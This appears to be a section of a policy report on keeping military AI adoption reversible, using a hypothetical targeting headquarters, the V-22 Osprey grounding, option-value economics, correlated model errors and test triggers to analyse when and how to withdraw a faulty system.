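| Three months after adoption | 40 | 2 | 22 | 18% |
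| Two years after, cleared analysts available | 100 | 12 | 12 | 83% |
| Two years after, new analysts need clearances | 100 | 18 | 6 | 167%, so no evidence suffices |

In the last case, even a commander who was certain of the fault would spend 100 points to prevent 60 points of harm.

Practical reversibility disappears before that point, because tests rarely give certainty. The headquarters can run its model on old reports whose significance is now known, but the model might behave differently on new ones. Suppose the best available tests could make the commander at most 70 percent sure. The commander could then justify withdrawal in the first case, but no test result would justify it in the second. With *C* at 100, withdrawal can be worthwhile only if the exit time is less than about 9.7 months. Perfect tests would extend the limit to 14 months. Better testing can therefore restore some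 practical reversibility without any change to staff or budgets.

The answer is also very sensitive to *D*. If the headquarters meant to keep the model for 60 months, and *C* stayed at 100, the confidence needed in the 18-month case would fall from an impossible 167 percent to 24 percent. In practice *C* would rise too, since more reports would go unread over the longer period. An organization can make withdrawal look pointless by repeatedly promising a better model in two years, much as British governments kept renewing their assumption that no great war would come for ten years. A new model also ends the harm only if it lacks the fault, so if competing models share the fault, *D* should run past the replacement date.

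The commander could instead switch the model off immediately, which ends the harm but leaves a gap until the fallback is ready. Suppose that in the 12-month case the gap causes a loss of 5 points a month, as it might in a quiet year. The total loss from switching off is then 160 points. Because this prevents all 24 months of harm, the confidence needed is 67 percent, lower than for gradual withdrawal. If the gap causes a loss of 15 points a month, as it might in a war, the total is 280 and no amount of evidence would justify switching off immediately. Switching off immediately is better than gradual withdrawal when the expected monthly harm, *p* × *h*, is greater than the monthly loss from the gap.

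### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, so much else depended on cars that they were hard to change.

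As an organization learns more about a system, the confidence that the rule requires for withdrawal also rises. Suppose that after three months of evidence, the commander of the headquarters could be at most 10 percent sure of the fault but would need to be 18 percent sure to justify withdrawal. After a year, the commander might be able to reach 45 percent and need only 39 percent (with *C* at 70 and *T* at 6). After two years, the commander could reach 70 percent but would need 83 percent. The commander can therefore justify withdrawal only for a period around the end of the first year. If testing had been slightly slower, withdrawal might never have been justified.

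Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" that resembles the growth in the headquarters' workload. Energy planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand did grow, which made the planners' forecast look correct. Similarly, the extra reports that the model attracted now make it look as if the headquarters needs the model.

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that following this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution.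 Croy also thinks that a less flexible course can be reasonable when a problem is urgent.

The objection applies more to *h* than to *C* or *T*. An auditor can count the analysts who have left and read the budget calendar without knowing what fault the model will have. But Croy is right that these figures can't show how much the headquarters should spend to keep withdrawal possible, because that depends on the chance of a serious fault. Croy proposes that developers always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. For an armed service, this might mean keeping a few headquarters that can work without a model, even if the rest can't.

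### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible choice should face a stricter test than a reversible one. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

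*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains the reasoning with the example of an owner who can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn before the later date whether preserving the land is better. Waiting lets the owner use that information to decide whether to develop, an option that developing now removes.

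The same reasoning applies when the headquarters decides whether to release its eighty analysts for good. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the model is sound, in which case their release will be worth 30 points in later years. There is a 30 percent chance that the model is faulty, and then their release will cost 50 points. The average is 21 − 15, or a gain of 6, so a planner who looks only at the average releases them now. But if the headquarters keeps them for a year and learns which case it is in, it can release them only if the model is sound. That is worth 30 points with a probability of 70 percent, or 21 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 15 points. In general, if *B* is the later benefit of releasing the analysts, the value of waiting is:

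E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0)

E is the average over the possible outcomes, and max is the larger of the two values. The difference is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice they would have made before.

The headquarters should keep its analysts for the year if doing so loses less than the 15 points gained by waiting, for example 12 points but not 20. That gain depends on learning something during the year, so a headquarters that keeps its analysts but never tests the model won't get it.

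Arrow and Fisher assumed that the owner would get the information whether or not they developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". With AI, people often discover faults only by using the system. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this can favor faster adoption instead of waiting.

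A numerical example shows how Gans's model works. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 60 percent chance that it also does damage of 2 in each. The second period counts for 10 percent less than the first. Full adoption in the first period brings an average loss of 0.2 and reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can reverse the adoption, it continues only if the technology proves harmless. The second period then adds 0.36 on average, for an overall gain of 0.16. If society can't reverse it, the second period brings another average loss, of 0.18, and the total loss is 0.38.

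Gans's argument for rapid adoption is therefore strong, but only where withdrawal is possible. A service that wants to adopt AI quickly and learn from its mistakes should work harder than a cautious one to keep its exit time short. Gans also finds that a limited trial can be worthwhile for what it reveals, even when adoption is irreversible.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people learning about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, when no one can undo an expansion. They find that a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The headquarters could similarly release at most five analysts a quarter, and fewer if tests raised doubts. After two years it would still have at least sixty,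 enough to read 1,200 reports a day without the model.

### How a rival raises the cost

A rival's adoption of AI raises *C*, because military performance matters relative to an opponent's. If the opposing headquarters also takes a day to choose its targets, returning to manual work may do little harm. If the opponent uses AI to choose them in an hour, returning to manual work could lose a battle. Suppose this adds 60 points to the exit cost three months after adoption. The confidence needed for withdrawal then rises from 18 percent to 45 percent, even though the model and the staff have not changed. A commander who is 30 percent sure of the fault should withdraw the model if the rival has not yet adopted AI, but keep it if the rival has.

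The Pentagon made this argument policy in its January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), which told its leaders that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This may be true of many systems, since losing a war would be worse than most software faults. But as a general instruction, it decides the comparison before anyone has estimated *h* for a particular fault.

Parts of the strategy would also make withdrawal harder to justify and slower to carry out. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and less testing means less confidence in any finding that might justify withdrawal. Exercises that don't meaningfully use AI face a budget review, which discourages the practice in working without AI that keeps exit time short. But the strategy also requires modular designs that let other companies replace a component, which should make substitution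 faster.

Commanders can overstate the effect of rivalry. The rival's system may have faults too, and a model that discards contradictory reports might give its owner a smaller advantage than one would expect from its speed. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition makes people less critical, because they compete to improve the same technology and stop considering alternatives. An estimate of *C* should therefore use evidence of what the rival's system achieves in practice, not just an announcement that the rival has bought one.

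### Justified continuation and refusal

An organization that keeps a faulty system may be making the right choice. If the commander is 60 percent sure of the fault and withdrawal requires 83 percent confidence, the headquarters should keep the model for now and tighten its checks. Its mistake was releasing analysts earlier without considering how their departure would affect *C* and *T*. Replacing the commander would not help, because a successor would face the same figures.

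An organization may also refuse to withdraw a system when withdrawal is still practical, which is a different problem. By any reasonable estimate, withdrawing the Army's Shadow drone would have been worthwhile years before the Army ended the program, because withdrawal was easy and the evidence for it was good. Making withdrawal even easier would have changed little. The Army needed someone with the authority to act on the evidence and no stake in the program.

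To tell the two apart, an auditor can ask the people in charge to estimate *C*, *h*, *D* and *T* and to say what evidence would change their minds. A commander who says "83 percent, and our tests can reach only 70" has described lost reversibility, which more analysts or better tests could restore. A commander who can't name any evidence is probably refusing if the exit cost is low. An organization can have both problems, in which case it needs both remedies.

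### Where the rule misleads

The rule works best for harm that builds up steadily and can be repaired. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from permanent losses, such as human extinction. For permanent losses, the arithmetic stops being useful. Suppose a fault could cause a single catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 points, and withdrawal would prevent it at a loss of 100 points. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 percent. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of a million points, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent. Nobody can measure such small chances with a few months of tests, so the decision would rest almost entirely on guesses. The catastrophe could also happen during the exit time, which makes gradual withdrawal a poor response.

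Small risks add up when a system acts often. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) calculates the chance of at least one irreversible loss as 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the risk from each action and *N* is the number of actions. If each of the headquarters' 10,000 daily reports carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance over a 30-day month would be about 26 percent. The formula assumes that the actions fail independently. If they share a fault, many may fail together or almost none may fail, so several months without a loss would be less reassuring than they seem.

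Some harms, such as the deaths of civilians whom the model wrongly marked as targets, may have no sensible value in points. A commander who can't put a number on *h* should work out how large it would have to be to justify withdrawal, rather than enter zero. In the 12-month case, a commander who is 50 percent sure the fault exists should withdraw if it does more than about 17 points of harm a month. Superiors can often say whether a harm is worse than that, even if they can't value it exactly.

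People outside the organization may bear much of the harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that companies can adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they count only part of the damage it may do to society. If the headquarters counted only 4 of the 10 points of monthly harm, it would think that withdrawing three months after adoption required 45 percent confidence, when the true figure is 18 percent. Withdrawal can also hurt outsiders, such as allied commands that would lose their morning list of targets, so a fair estimate has to count the effects on outsiders of both keeping the system and withdrawing it.

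The people who know most about *C* and *T* are usually the system's users, who may want to keep it. Collingridge thought that technical experts were often too optimistic and served the needs of the large organizations that employed them. Fairly small exaggerations can change the decision. If the true exit cost is 60 points and the exit time is 8 months, withdrawal requires 38 percent confidence. If users overstate both by 50 percent, the requirement doubles to 75 percent. Officials who have already decided to remove a system have the opposite incentive and may promise an unrealistically early finish. An estimate should therefore come from someone who gains nothing from either answer and rest as far as possible on measurements, such as how many reports the remaining analysts can read in a week with the model switched off.

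## Keeping an alternative in working order

The hypothetical headquarters would need twelve months to withdraw its model, mostly to restore things it once had: funding for analysts, a training course and a manual procedure. It could have kept them by paying a smaller sum each year. The value of such a fallback became clear when the US Navy and Marine Corps had to stop flying the same aircraft at the same time, and only the Navy still had the older aircraft it was replacing.

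### The Osprey grounding

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like a plane. The Marine Corps uses it to move troops and supplies, the Air Force to fly special operations missions, and the Navy to carry people, mail and spare parts to aircraft carriers. On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. The military suspended all Osprey flights on December 6, after early evidence suggested that a component had failed, and cleared the aircraft to fly again 93 days later, on March 8, 2024, according to the U.S. Navy's *NAVAIR returns V-22 Osprey to flight status* (2024).

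The Navy was partway through replacing the C-2A Greyhound, a propeller plane that dates from the 1960s, with the Osprey when the Ospreys were grounded. Military Times (2023) reported that only the West Coast carriers had switched. A squadron in Norfolk, Virginia, still had 15 Greyhounds, and the Navy sent some of them to Pacific carriers that would otherwise have had no delivery aircraft, according to Scott (2024). Breaking Defense's *With Ospreys grounded, Navy surges last squadron of legacy C-2A Greyhounds* (2024) reports that in February the head of naval aviation described the effects so far as "limited operational impacts" but expected significant ones if the grounding continued.

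The Marine Corps had retired the CH-46, the helicopter its Ospreys replaced, in 2015. It moved much of the work to the larger CH-53E, whose average age was already almost 33 years in 2021, according to Task & Purpose's *Are Marines relying more on the CH-53E helicopters*. Colonel Matthew Danner, whose unit in the Pacific had lost the use of 11 Ospreys, told Military Times (2024) and other outlets that he could still move the same number of people and things but would struggle to do it five days in a row.

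The Marines also kept flying some Ospreys. USNI News (2023) reported that a unit in the Red Sea and the Mediterranean could use them in an emergency if a three-star commander approved. Marines in Africa flew them from mid-January under another exemption. A year later, according to Wilson (2025) in *Smith*, the Marine Corps commandant said that in a crisis the groundings would "be lifted due to operational necessity". For a service without a good fallback, a suspension may therefore last only until the service badly needs the aircraft.

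The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Marine Corps. In June 2025 the Marines had 348 Ospreys and would have had to keep hundreds of old helicopters as a backup, while the Navy had 29 and could cover much of its need with 15 old planes. The Navy also used its Ospreys for one main task. Still, the Navy could supply distant carriers in those months because it had not yet finished retiring the Greyhound.

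### A fallback already in decline

The Navy was already winding down its fallback, the C-2A Greyhound, when it needed the plane again. The squadron that trained Greyhound crews had marked the official end of that training with a ceremonial flight on October 30, a month before the crash, according to Naval Aviation News' *VAW-120 Participates in Final Flight of C-2A Greyhound* (2024). Another Greyhound squadron closed on December 8, two days after the grounding began. The Norfolk squadron had slowed its operations to prepare for closure in 2026, and some of its pilots had moved to other jobs. TWZ's *CMV-22 Grounding Was "Wakeup Call" For Navy* (2025) reports that the Navy brought crews back from squadrons that flew the E-2, a radar plane with a closely related design.

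AviationPros' *Demand for Older Norfolk-Based Cargo Planes Surges After Navy Stand-Down* (2024) reports that one detachment of two planes and about 50 sailors deployed with three weeks' notice, when crews normally get around six months. The squadron planned to send out five detachments within a year, compared with the usual two or three. Parts were hard to find because the Navy had closed the units that supplied them and sent retired planes to a storage yard in the desert.

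The timing was also lucky. According to Seapower, an admiral had told Congress a few years earlier that buying more Ospreys would let the Navy retire the Greyhound by fiscal 2024 instead of 2027. Fiscal 2024 began two months before the grounding, so if the Navy had met that schedule, it might have had no Greyhounds to send.

### After the grounding

Osprey squadrons needed retraining after they got permission to fly again. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Returns MV-22 to Flight Status* (2024) set out a three-phase plan for 17 squadrons, some of which would not be ready until late spring or early summer. Danner had predicted in January that his unit would be "back at 100%" within a couple of days of getting permission. Some junior Navy crew members went about five months without flying, a wing's deputy commander said in Breaking Defense's *'Considerable' effects* (2025). A suspension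 can therefore erode skill with the suspended system too, and a headquarters that paused its model for three months would need time to get used to it again.

Ospreys also had to stay within 30 minutes of a landing site. This mattered most to the Navy, since a carrier may be far from land. On some days, the Ospreys aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* could not fly. The Navy began lifting its restrictions in January 2026, after mechanical fixes, according to Altman's *The C-2 Greyhound Has Made Its Last Landing Aboard A Carrier* (2026).

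Two official reviews of the Osprey appeared in December 2025. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy command responsible for the aircraft, found it airworthy under existing controls and made 32 recommendations. GAO's review was more critical, and *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026) summarized its findings for Congress. Of 79 aircraft safety risks the program had assessed since 2010, 34 were still unresolved in June 2025. Six of those were general hazards of military flying, and the other 28 had a median age of about nine years. Serious accidents had become more frequent in the Marine Corps and Air Force fleets, although the Navy's version had not had one by the end of fiscal 2024.

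In February 2026 a gearbox failure forced a Marine Osprey to make an emergency landing in Hawaii. Defense One's *Another Osprey makes emergency landing* (2026) reports that the Navy and Air Force expect to finish their gearbox upgrades in 2029 and the Marine Corps in 2033. Despite the unfinished upgrades, the Navy retired the Greyhound, and the last one flew to a museum in Florida on July 28, 2026 (U.S. Navy, *C-2A Greyhound's Six Decades of Service Ends with Landing at NAS Pensacola*, 2026). On the same day, the Marine Corps accepted its 359th and last Osprey (Sampson, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*, 2026). The Marine Corps plans to fly its Ospreys through 2055.

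The Navy had reasons to retire the Greyhound. The planes were old, and in 2017 only 32 percent were fit to fly their missions. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that Navy officials also think a new heavy helicopter, the CH-53K, could do the job. The report listed keeping the Greyhound longer among the options for Congress. But if the military grounds the Osprey again before 2029, the Navy will have to manage without the planes that helped it through the last grounding.

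### People who work without the system

The most dependable fallback is a group that does real work by the older method every day, as the Norfolk squadron did. At the headquarters, this could be thirty analysts who read 600 reports a day without the model. They would stay skilled, give the headquarters a reason to keep running the training course, and notice when the manual procedure no longer matched current forms and offices.

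The thirty analysts could also help find faults. If they read a random sample of the reports that the model reads, and someone compared the results each week, they would catch a model that discarded contradictory reports, because they would have read some of those reports themselves. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that organizations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to examine what a system recommends. It is a perspective article without new data, but its description fits the headquarters, where the remaining twenty analysts see only what the model proposes.

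At $150,000 each, the thirty analysts would cost $4.5 million a year. The unit would probably weaken through small, reasonable decisions. A commander might borrow five analysts for an urgent job and return three. Ambitious officers might ask for postings with the model because those lead to promotion. Rotating everyone through the unit for a few months would protect careers and spread the skill, but each person would get less practice.

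### Exercises with the AI switched off

Exercises cost less than a permanent unit because the same staff do both jobs. Danner's Marines practiced working without Ospreys by accident, because the grounding came two days after they had begun a large exercise in Japan. They had to seize an airfield, and managed it with four CH-53Es and seven light attack helicopters instead of the Ospreys they would normally have used.

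That success shows why the length of time without a system matters. Judging by one operation, the unit could do without its Ospreys, but Danner doubted it could keep up the pace for days. A headquarters that switches off its model for one day can postpone routine work, put its best people on the most important reports and let the model clear the backlog the next morning. Over a week, unread reports would pile up, and the planners who wait for the morning list would have to find another way to work.

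Exercising the fallback reduces output for a week, which a headquarters can tolerate in peacetime but perhaps not in war. The exercises also tend to get easier, because staff who know the date finish urgent work beforehand, and an officer whose appraisal depends on a good result will choose a quiet week. An unannounced date helps, as does a rule that the people on duty must take part. Even realistic exercises may be too infrequent to prevent skill loss, so they are better for testing a fallback than for maintaining it.

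### Fielding in stages

When an organization introduces a system in one place at a time, the places still using the old system serve as a fallback. Nobody has to justify them in the budget as a backup, because they are doing ordinary work. The Navy got most of its protection this way, because it equipped the West Coast carriers first and East Coast crews were still flying Greyhounds.

Running two systems means paying for two sets of parts, training courses and specialists, and the sites that switch last wait longer for the new system's improvements. The protection from keeping the old system also shrinks with each stage of the switch and ends with the last one, usually on a date chosen years earlier. After the grounding, the Navy paused the Greyhound's retirement but kept 2026 as the final year.

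A service could instead make the last stage depend on evidence that the model is reliable. At the headquarters, the commander might keep the final thirty analysts until the model had gone a year without a serious fault while independent staff checked its work. A named official would need the authority to waive this condition, or it would probably lapse the first time it became inconvenient.

### Money, interfaces and contracts

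To keep a fallback, the headquarters has to pay every year for people and practice, and if it withdraws the model, it needs a larger sum at once to bring analysts back. Budget officers see money reserved for this rehiring as idle. American operating funds also usually expire at the end of the fiscal year, so a commander can't save them up. Standing permission to move a set amount from the software budget into hiring would serve the same purpose as a reserve, provided that someone raises the amount as salaries rise.

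An interface that accepts several models makes substitution faster, but it takes engineering time and may rule out features that only one supplier offers. It becomes less useful as staff adjust their prompts and procedures to the model they use most. Eventually the second model still connects but gives poor answers. The headquarters could check for this by running one ordinary day's reports through the second model every quarter. The interface helps with withdrawing AI only if it can also send work to a person.

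Contracts can require the supplier to hand over data and workflows in a form that other software can read, and to keep the service running at a fixed price during the exit period. The supplier will charge for those promises. The promises also go out of date as staff build workflows that the contract does not mention, so the headquarters should repeat its trial export every year. The Greyhound's missing parts suggest also checking the contracts with the fallback's own suppliers, which may close once their main customer leaves.

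### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Signing up several suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026, protects against losing one of them to a dispute or an outage, but much less against a fault their models share. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, and there is evidence that separately built models also make similar mistakes.

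*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

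Suppose the headquarters uses a second model to check the first on 1,000 judgments, each with four possible answers, and both models are wrong on 50 of them. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the check misses 30 errors. It would miss about 17 if each model chose among the wrong answers at random. The check still catches the other 20 and any case in which only one model is wrong, but a commander who assumed that the models failed independently would trust the check too much.

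The 60 percent figure does not apply directly to military work, because test questions are unlike intelligence reports and the models in the study are now old. The finding about accuracy is more troubling, because a headquarters will naturally choose the most accurate models it can get. Before counting a second model as protection against a particular fault, the headquarters should test it for that fault. Here it could give both models the reports that the first one discarded.

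### The case against fallbacks

Every measure here uses money or people that could have gone into making the new system work. War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation* describes a trade-off, familiar from business research, between exploring new methods and performing existing ones well. Only a handful of companies can claim to balance the two. The article warns about innovation, but the same trade-off is also a reason against keeping fallbacks, because a service that tries to be good at both methods may end up mediocre at both. The thirty analysts would not be learning to use the model, and the rest would get less help from experienced colleagues.

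A fallback can also slow adoption, because staff who dislike the model can point to the old unit as proof that nobody needs to change. In a war, that delay could lead to deaths.

The older method may also be dangerous. During the Osprey grounding, a CH-53E crashed and killed five Marines. Experts told Task & Purpose that the grounding had almost certainly increased the use of those aging helicopters, though the magazine did not report that the extra flying caused the crash. Tired analysts working from an old manual would also make mistakes, some of them worse than the model's.

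These are good reasons not to keep a fallback for everything. The objection about mediocrity is weakest when a small, separate group keeps the old method, as at Norfolk, because most of the staff can then specialize in the new one. Settling the objection about cost requires numbers.

### Pricing a fallback as insurance

Keeping a fallback is like buying insurance. The organization pays a premium every year and benefits only if it needs to withdraw the system. Suppose the headquarters spends $4.5 million a year to keep its thirty unaided analysts and another $1.5 million on exercises, the training course and trial exports. At $1 million per point, as before, the premium is 6 points a year.

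Suppose that, after testing, the commander is 70 percent sure the model has a fault that does 10 points of harm a month, and that the headquarters would otherwise use the model for another 24 months.

- Without the fallback, withdrawal would cost 100 points and take 12 months. The threshold rule requires 83 percent confidence, so the commander keeps the model. The average loss is 0.7 × 10 × 24, or 168 points.
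- With the fallback, the manual procedure is still in use and fewer analysts have to return. Suppose this cuts the exit cost to 80 points and the exit time to 4 months. The commander now needs only 40 percent confidence and withdraws the model. The average loss is 80 + 0.7 × 10 × 4, or 108 points.

The fallback saves 60 points each time such a finding arises and takes 6 points a year to maintain, so it is worth keeping if the chance of such a finding is above 10 percent a year. At 20 percent, it saves the headquarters an average of 12 points a year, compared with the 6 needed to maintain it. At 2 percent, it saves an average of only 1.2.

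The table changes one assumption at a time. "Never" means that the fallback would not pay for itself however often such findings arose.

| Situation | Average loss without fallback | Average loss with fallback | Saving | Yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 168 | 108 | 60 | 10% |
| Fault does 20 points of harm a month | 268 | 136 | 132 | about 5% |
| Earlier exit leaves more reports unread, adding 20 points | 168 | 128 | 40 | 15% |
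| Fault does 3 points of harm a month | 50 | 50 | 0 | Never |
| A rival's AI adds 60 points to the exit cost | 168 | 168 | 0 | Never |
| Fallback exists only on paper | 168 | 168 | 0 | Never |

If the model's fault were mild, the commander would keep using it anyway, so a headquarters that uses AI only for work where errors do little harm should not pay for a fallback. Against a rival, withdrawing the model would do no better on average than keeping it, even with thirty practiced analysts, because the headquarters would fall too far behind its opponent. A fallback meant for war would need to be larger, or the older method faster, and either would raise the premium.

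In the last row, the headquarters still gives up its 6 points a year, but the thirty analysts have gradually moved into other work and the exit time has risen back to twelve months. This is worse than having no fallback, because the commander is giving up those points for protection that no longer exists and may take more risks by counting on it. Regular exercises are worth their share of the premium mainly because they reveal this problem.

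Several headquarters could cut the cost by sharing one fallback. If five split the cost of the thirty analysts and their training, each one's share would be 1.2 points a year, and the fallback would be worth keeping even if the yearly chance of needing it were just 2 percent. That works only if they need it at different times. If all five use the same model, or different models with the same fault, they may all need the analysts in the same week. Each would then get six people, who could read 120 reports a day. Similarly, the Norfolk squadron had split the world with another squadron, but after the grounding its 15 planes had to cover all of it.

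## Deciding to withdraw: evidence, triggers and authority

A headquarters with thirty practiced analysts in reserve may still keep using a faulty model because nobody can show that it is faulty, or because the person who can show it has no power to stop it. Before it can sensibly order a withdrawal, the organization needs a test that can find the fault, a withdrawal threshold set in advance, an official with the authority to act on the result, and staff who can report a fault without suffering for it.

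### A test that can find the fault

Checking whether the proposed targets are real would not reveal the fault in the hypothetical headquarters' model. If the model proposes 500 targets a day and analysts confirm that 475 are real, it scores 95 percent. It could keep that score while discarding every report that contradicted an earlier proposal, because the score covers only what the model passes on. To find the fault, a tester could add 100 old reports of known importance to the day's flow, 50 of which contradict earlier proposals. If 45 of the other 50 reach the analysts but only 20 of the contradictory ones do, the commander has evidence of the fault to act on.

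Someone has to suspect a fault before designing such a test. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that some faults build up over long interactions, so a system can pass every test that asks one question at a time and still fail in extended use. They also describe "calibration debt", in which staff trust a system more with each satisfactory day, while serious failures are too rare to correct that trust. Peacetime results may also mislead. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that AI depends on plentiful data and repeated practice, and that war offers little of either.

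The air war against Iran produced a great deal of wartime data, but data helps only if someone records which answers were right. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. They also discuss an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Without a record of what each component contributed to a strike, a commander might withdraw a sound model after a disaster or keep a faulty one.

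### Who tests military AI

The Pentagon has an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half and gave it seven days to do it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. A smaller office for responsible AI began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout program and an order to work in person. The Pentagon relies heavily on the suppliers' own benchmarks.

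Congress authorized three new bodies in the 2026 defense act: a "sandbox" for testing AI, a team from several offices to evaluate it, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing it. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

Meanwhile, on May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each releases a new model every three months, testers will have 32 models to test a year, or one about every 11 days.

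Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for more independent testing. Their account may leave out classified tests that program offices run themselves. Those tests would help a commander, but the people who run a program have a stake in the program passing.

### The case for fielding first

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures accordingly. The published text doesn't contain the one-month rule that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it. The memorandum also orders standard test methods within 120 days, and an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

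In the memorandum, the White House argues that earlier bureaucracy slowed adoption and created dangerous dependence on single suppliers, while rivals went ahead with their own military AI. Speed can also help safety, because a service that waits for a newer model keeps using the older one, with any faults the newer one has fixed. A single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, so by the time reviewers approve a model, its maker has often replaced it. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, agree that the Pentagon should have removed many of its barriers long ago.

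Thirty days is long enough for some tests. The headquarters could run its planted-report test on a new model in a day if it had already prepared the reports. But a month is usually too short to find a fault that nobody suspects, and replacing models often makes such faults harder to find. The hypothetical commander needed two years of evidence to become 70 percent sure of the fault. If the model changed every three months, evidence about one version would apply only partly to the next, and the commander might never become that sure.

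Kane and Chaudhry suggest that security reviewers could give quick provisional approval and then keep monitoring the software, while independent testers would still have to check that each new version does the job before a targeting cell uses it. This seems a good compromise, though it depends on testers being available.

### A worked trigger

A threshold is most useful when a commander sets it before seeing the result. The British army held tank exercises between the wars and then found reasons to discount the ones that went badly.

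The Army's 2024 accuracy figures, 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, are probably out of date but can serve as an example. Suppose a commander decides to restrict the system if its accuracy falls more than 10 points below the analysts', or below 74 percent. Every week, staff from outside the program test the system on a set of objects whose identities they already know. The table gives the system's chance of failing a weekly test at different levels of true accuracy.

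| Objects in the test | The system fails with | Fails if truly 84% accurate | Fails if truly 70% accurate | Fails if truly 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fewer than 37 right | 2% | 67% | 97% |
| 200 | Fewer than 148 right | Under 0.1% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

With 50 test objects, a system as good as the analysts would fail by bad luck about once a year, and staff might learn to ignore the alarm. With 200, false alarms would almost disappear, and a system with 70 percent accuracy would have less than a 2 percent chance of passing two weeks in a row. The test set has to change over time, because enemies change their camouflage and a supplier may tune the system to familiar images.

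A system with the 2024 accuracy would almost certainly fail in the first week. Analysts can correct some of its errors, though, so that failure would not prove that the Army should have stopped using Maven in 2024. Out of 1,000 objects, the system would get 400 wrong, while analysts working alone would get 160 wrong. Analysts reviewing the system's answers would have to catch at least 240 of its errors to match their accuracy without it, assuming they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The commander should therefore measure accuracy both before and after review. If the reviewed answers are good enough, the commander can keep the system and make sure the reviewers have enough time.

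Whoever writes the trigger should also specify what happens when it is met. After one failure, for example, a second analyst might check every identification within 24 hours. After two failures in a row, the commander might suspend the system. A more senior officer could waive the suspension in writing for a week at a time. The milder response can rest on weaker evidence because it does less harm if the alarm is false.

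Commanders may object that a fixed threshold could stop a system in the middle of a battle, when losing it would do the most damage. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for wartime, as long as the commander chooses it in peacetime. During a battle, the commander will be tempted to choose one that the system already meets.

### When restriction is enough

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for an anti-radar missile and killed both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the batteries worked in a largely automatic mode that had conditioned their operators to trust them without question. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found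 that the operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held. Patriot was a mature weapon with one narrow purpose that the Army had tested for decades.

The military kept Patriot and moved toward giving crews more control over firing, as the task force recommended. Withdrawal would have left troops without their main defense against ballistic missiles. The danger also came largely from automatic firing, which the Army could restrict while keeping the radar and missiles.

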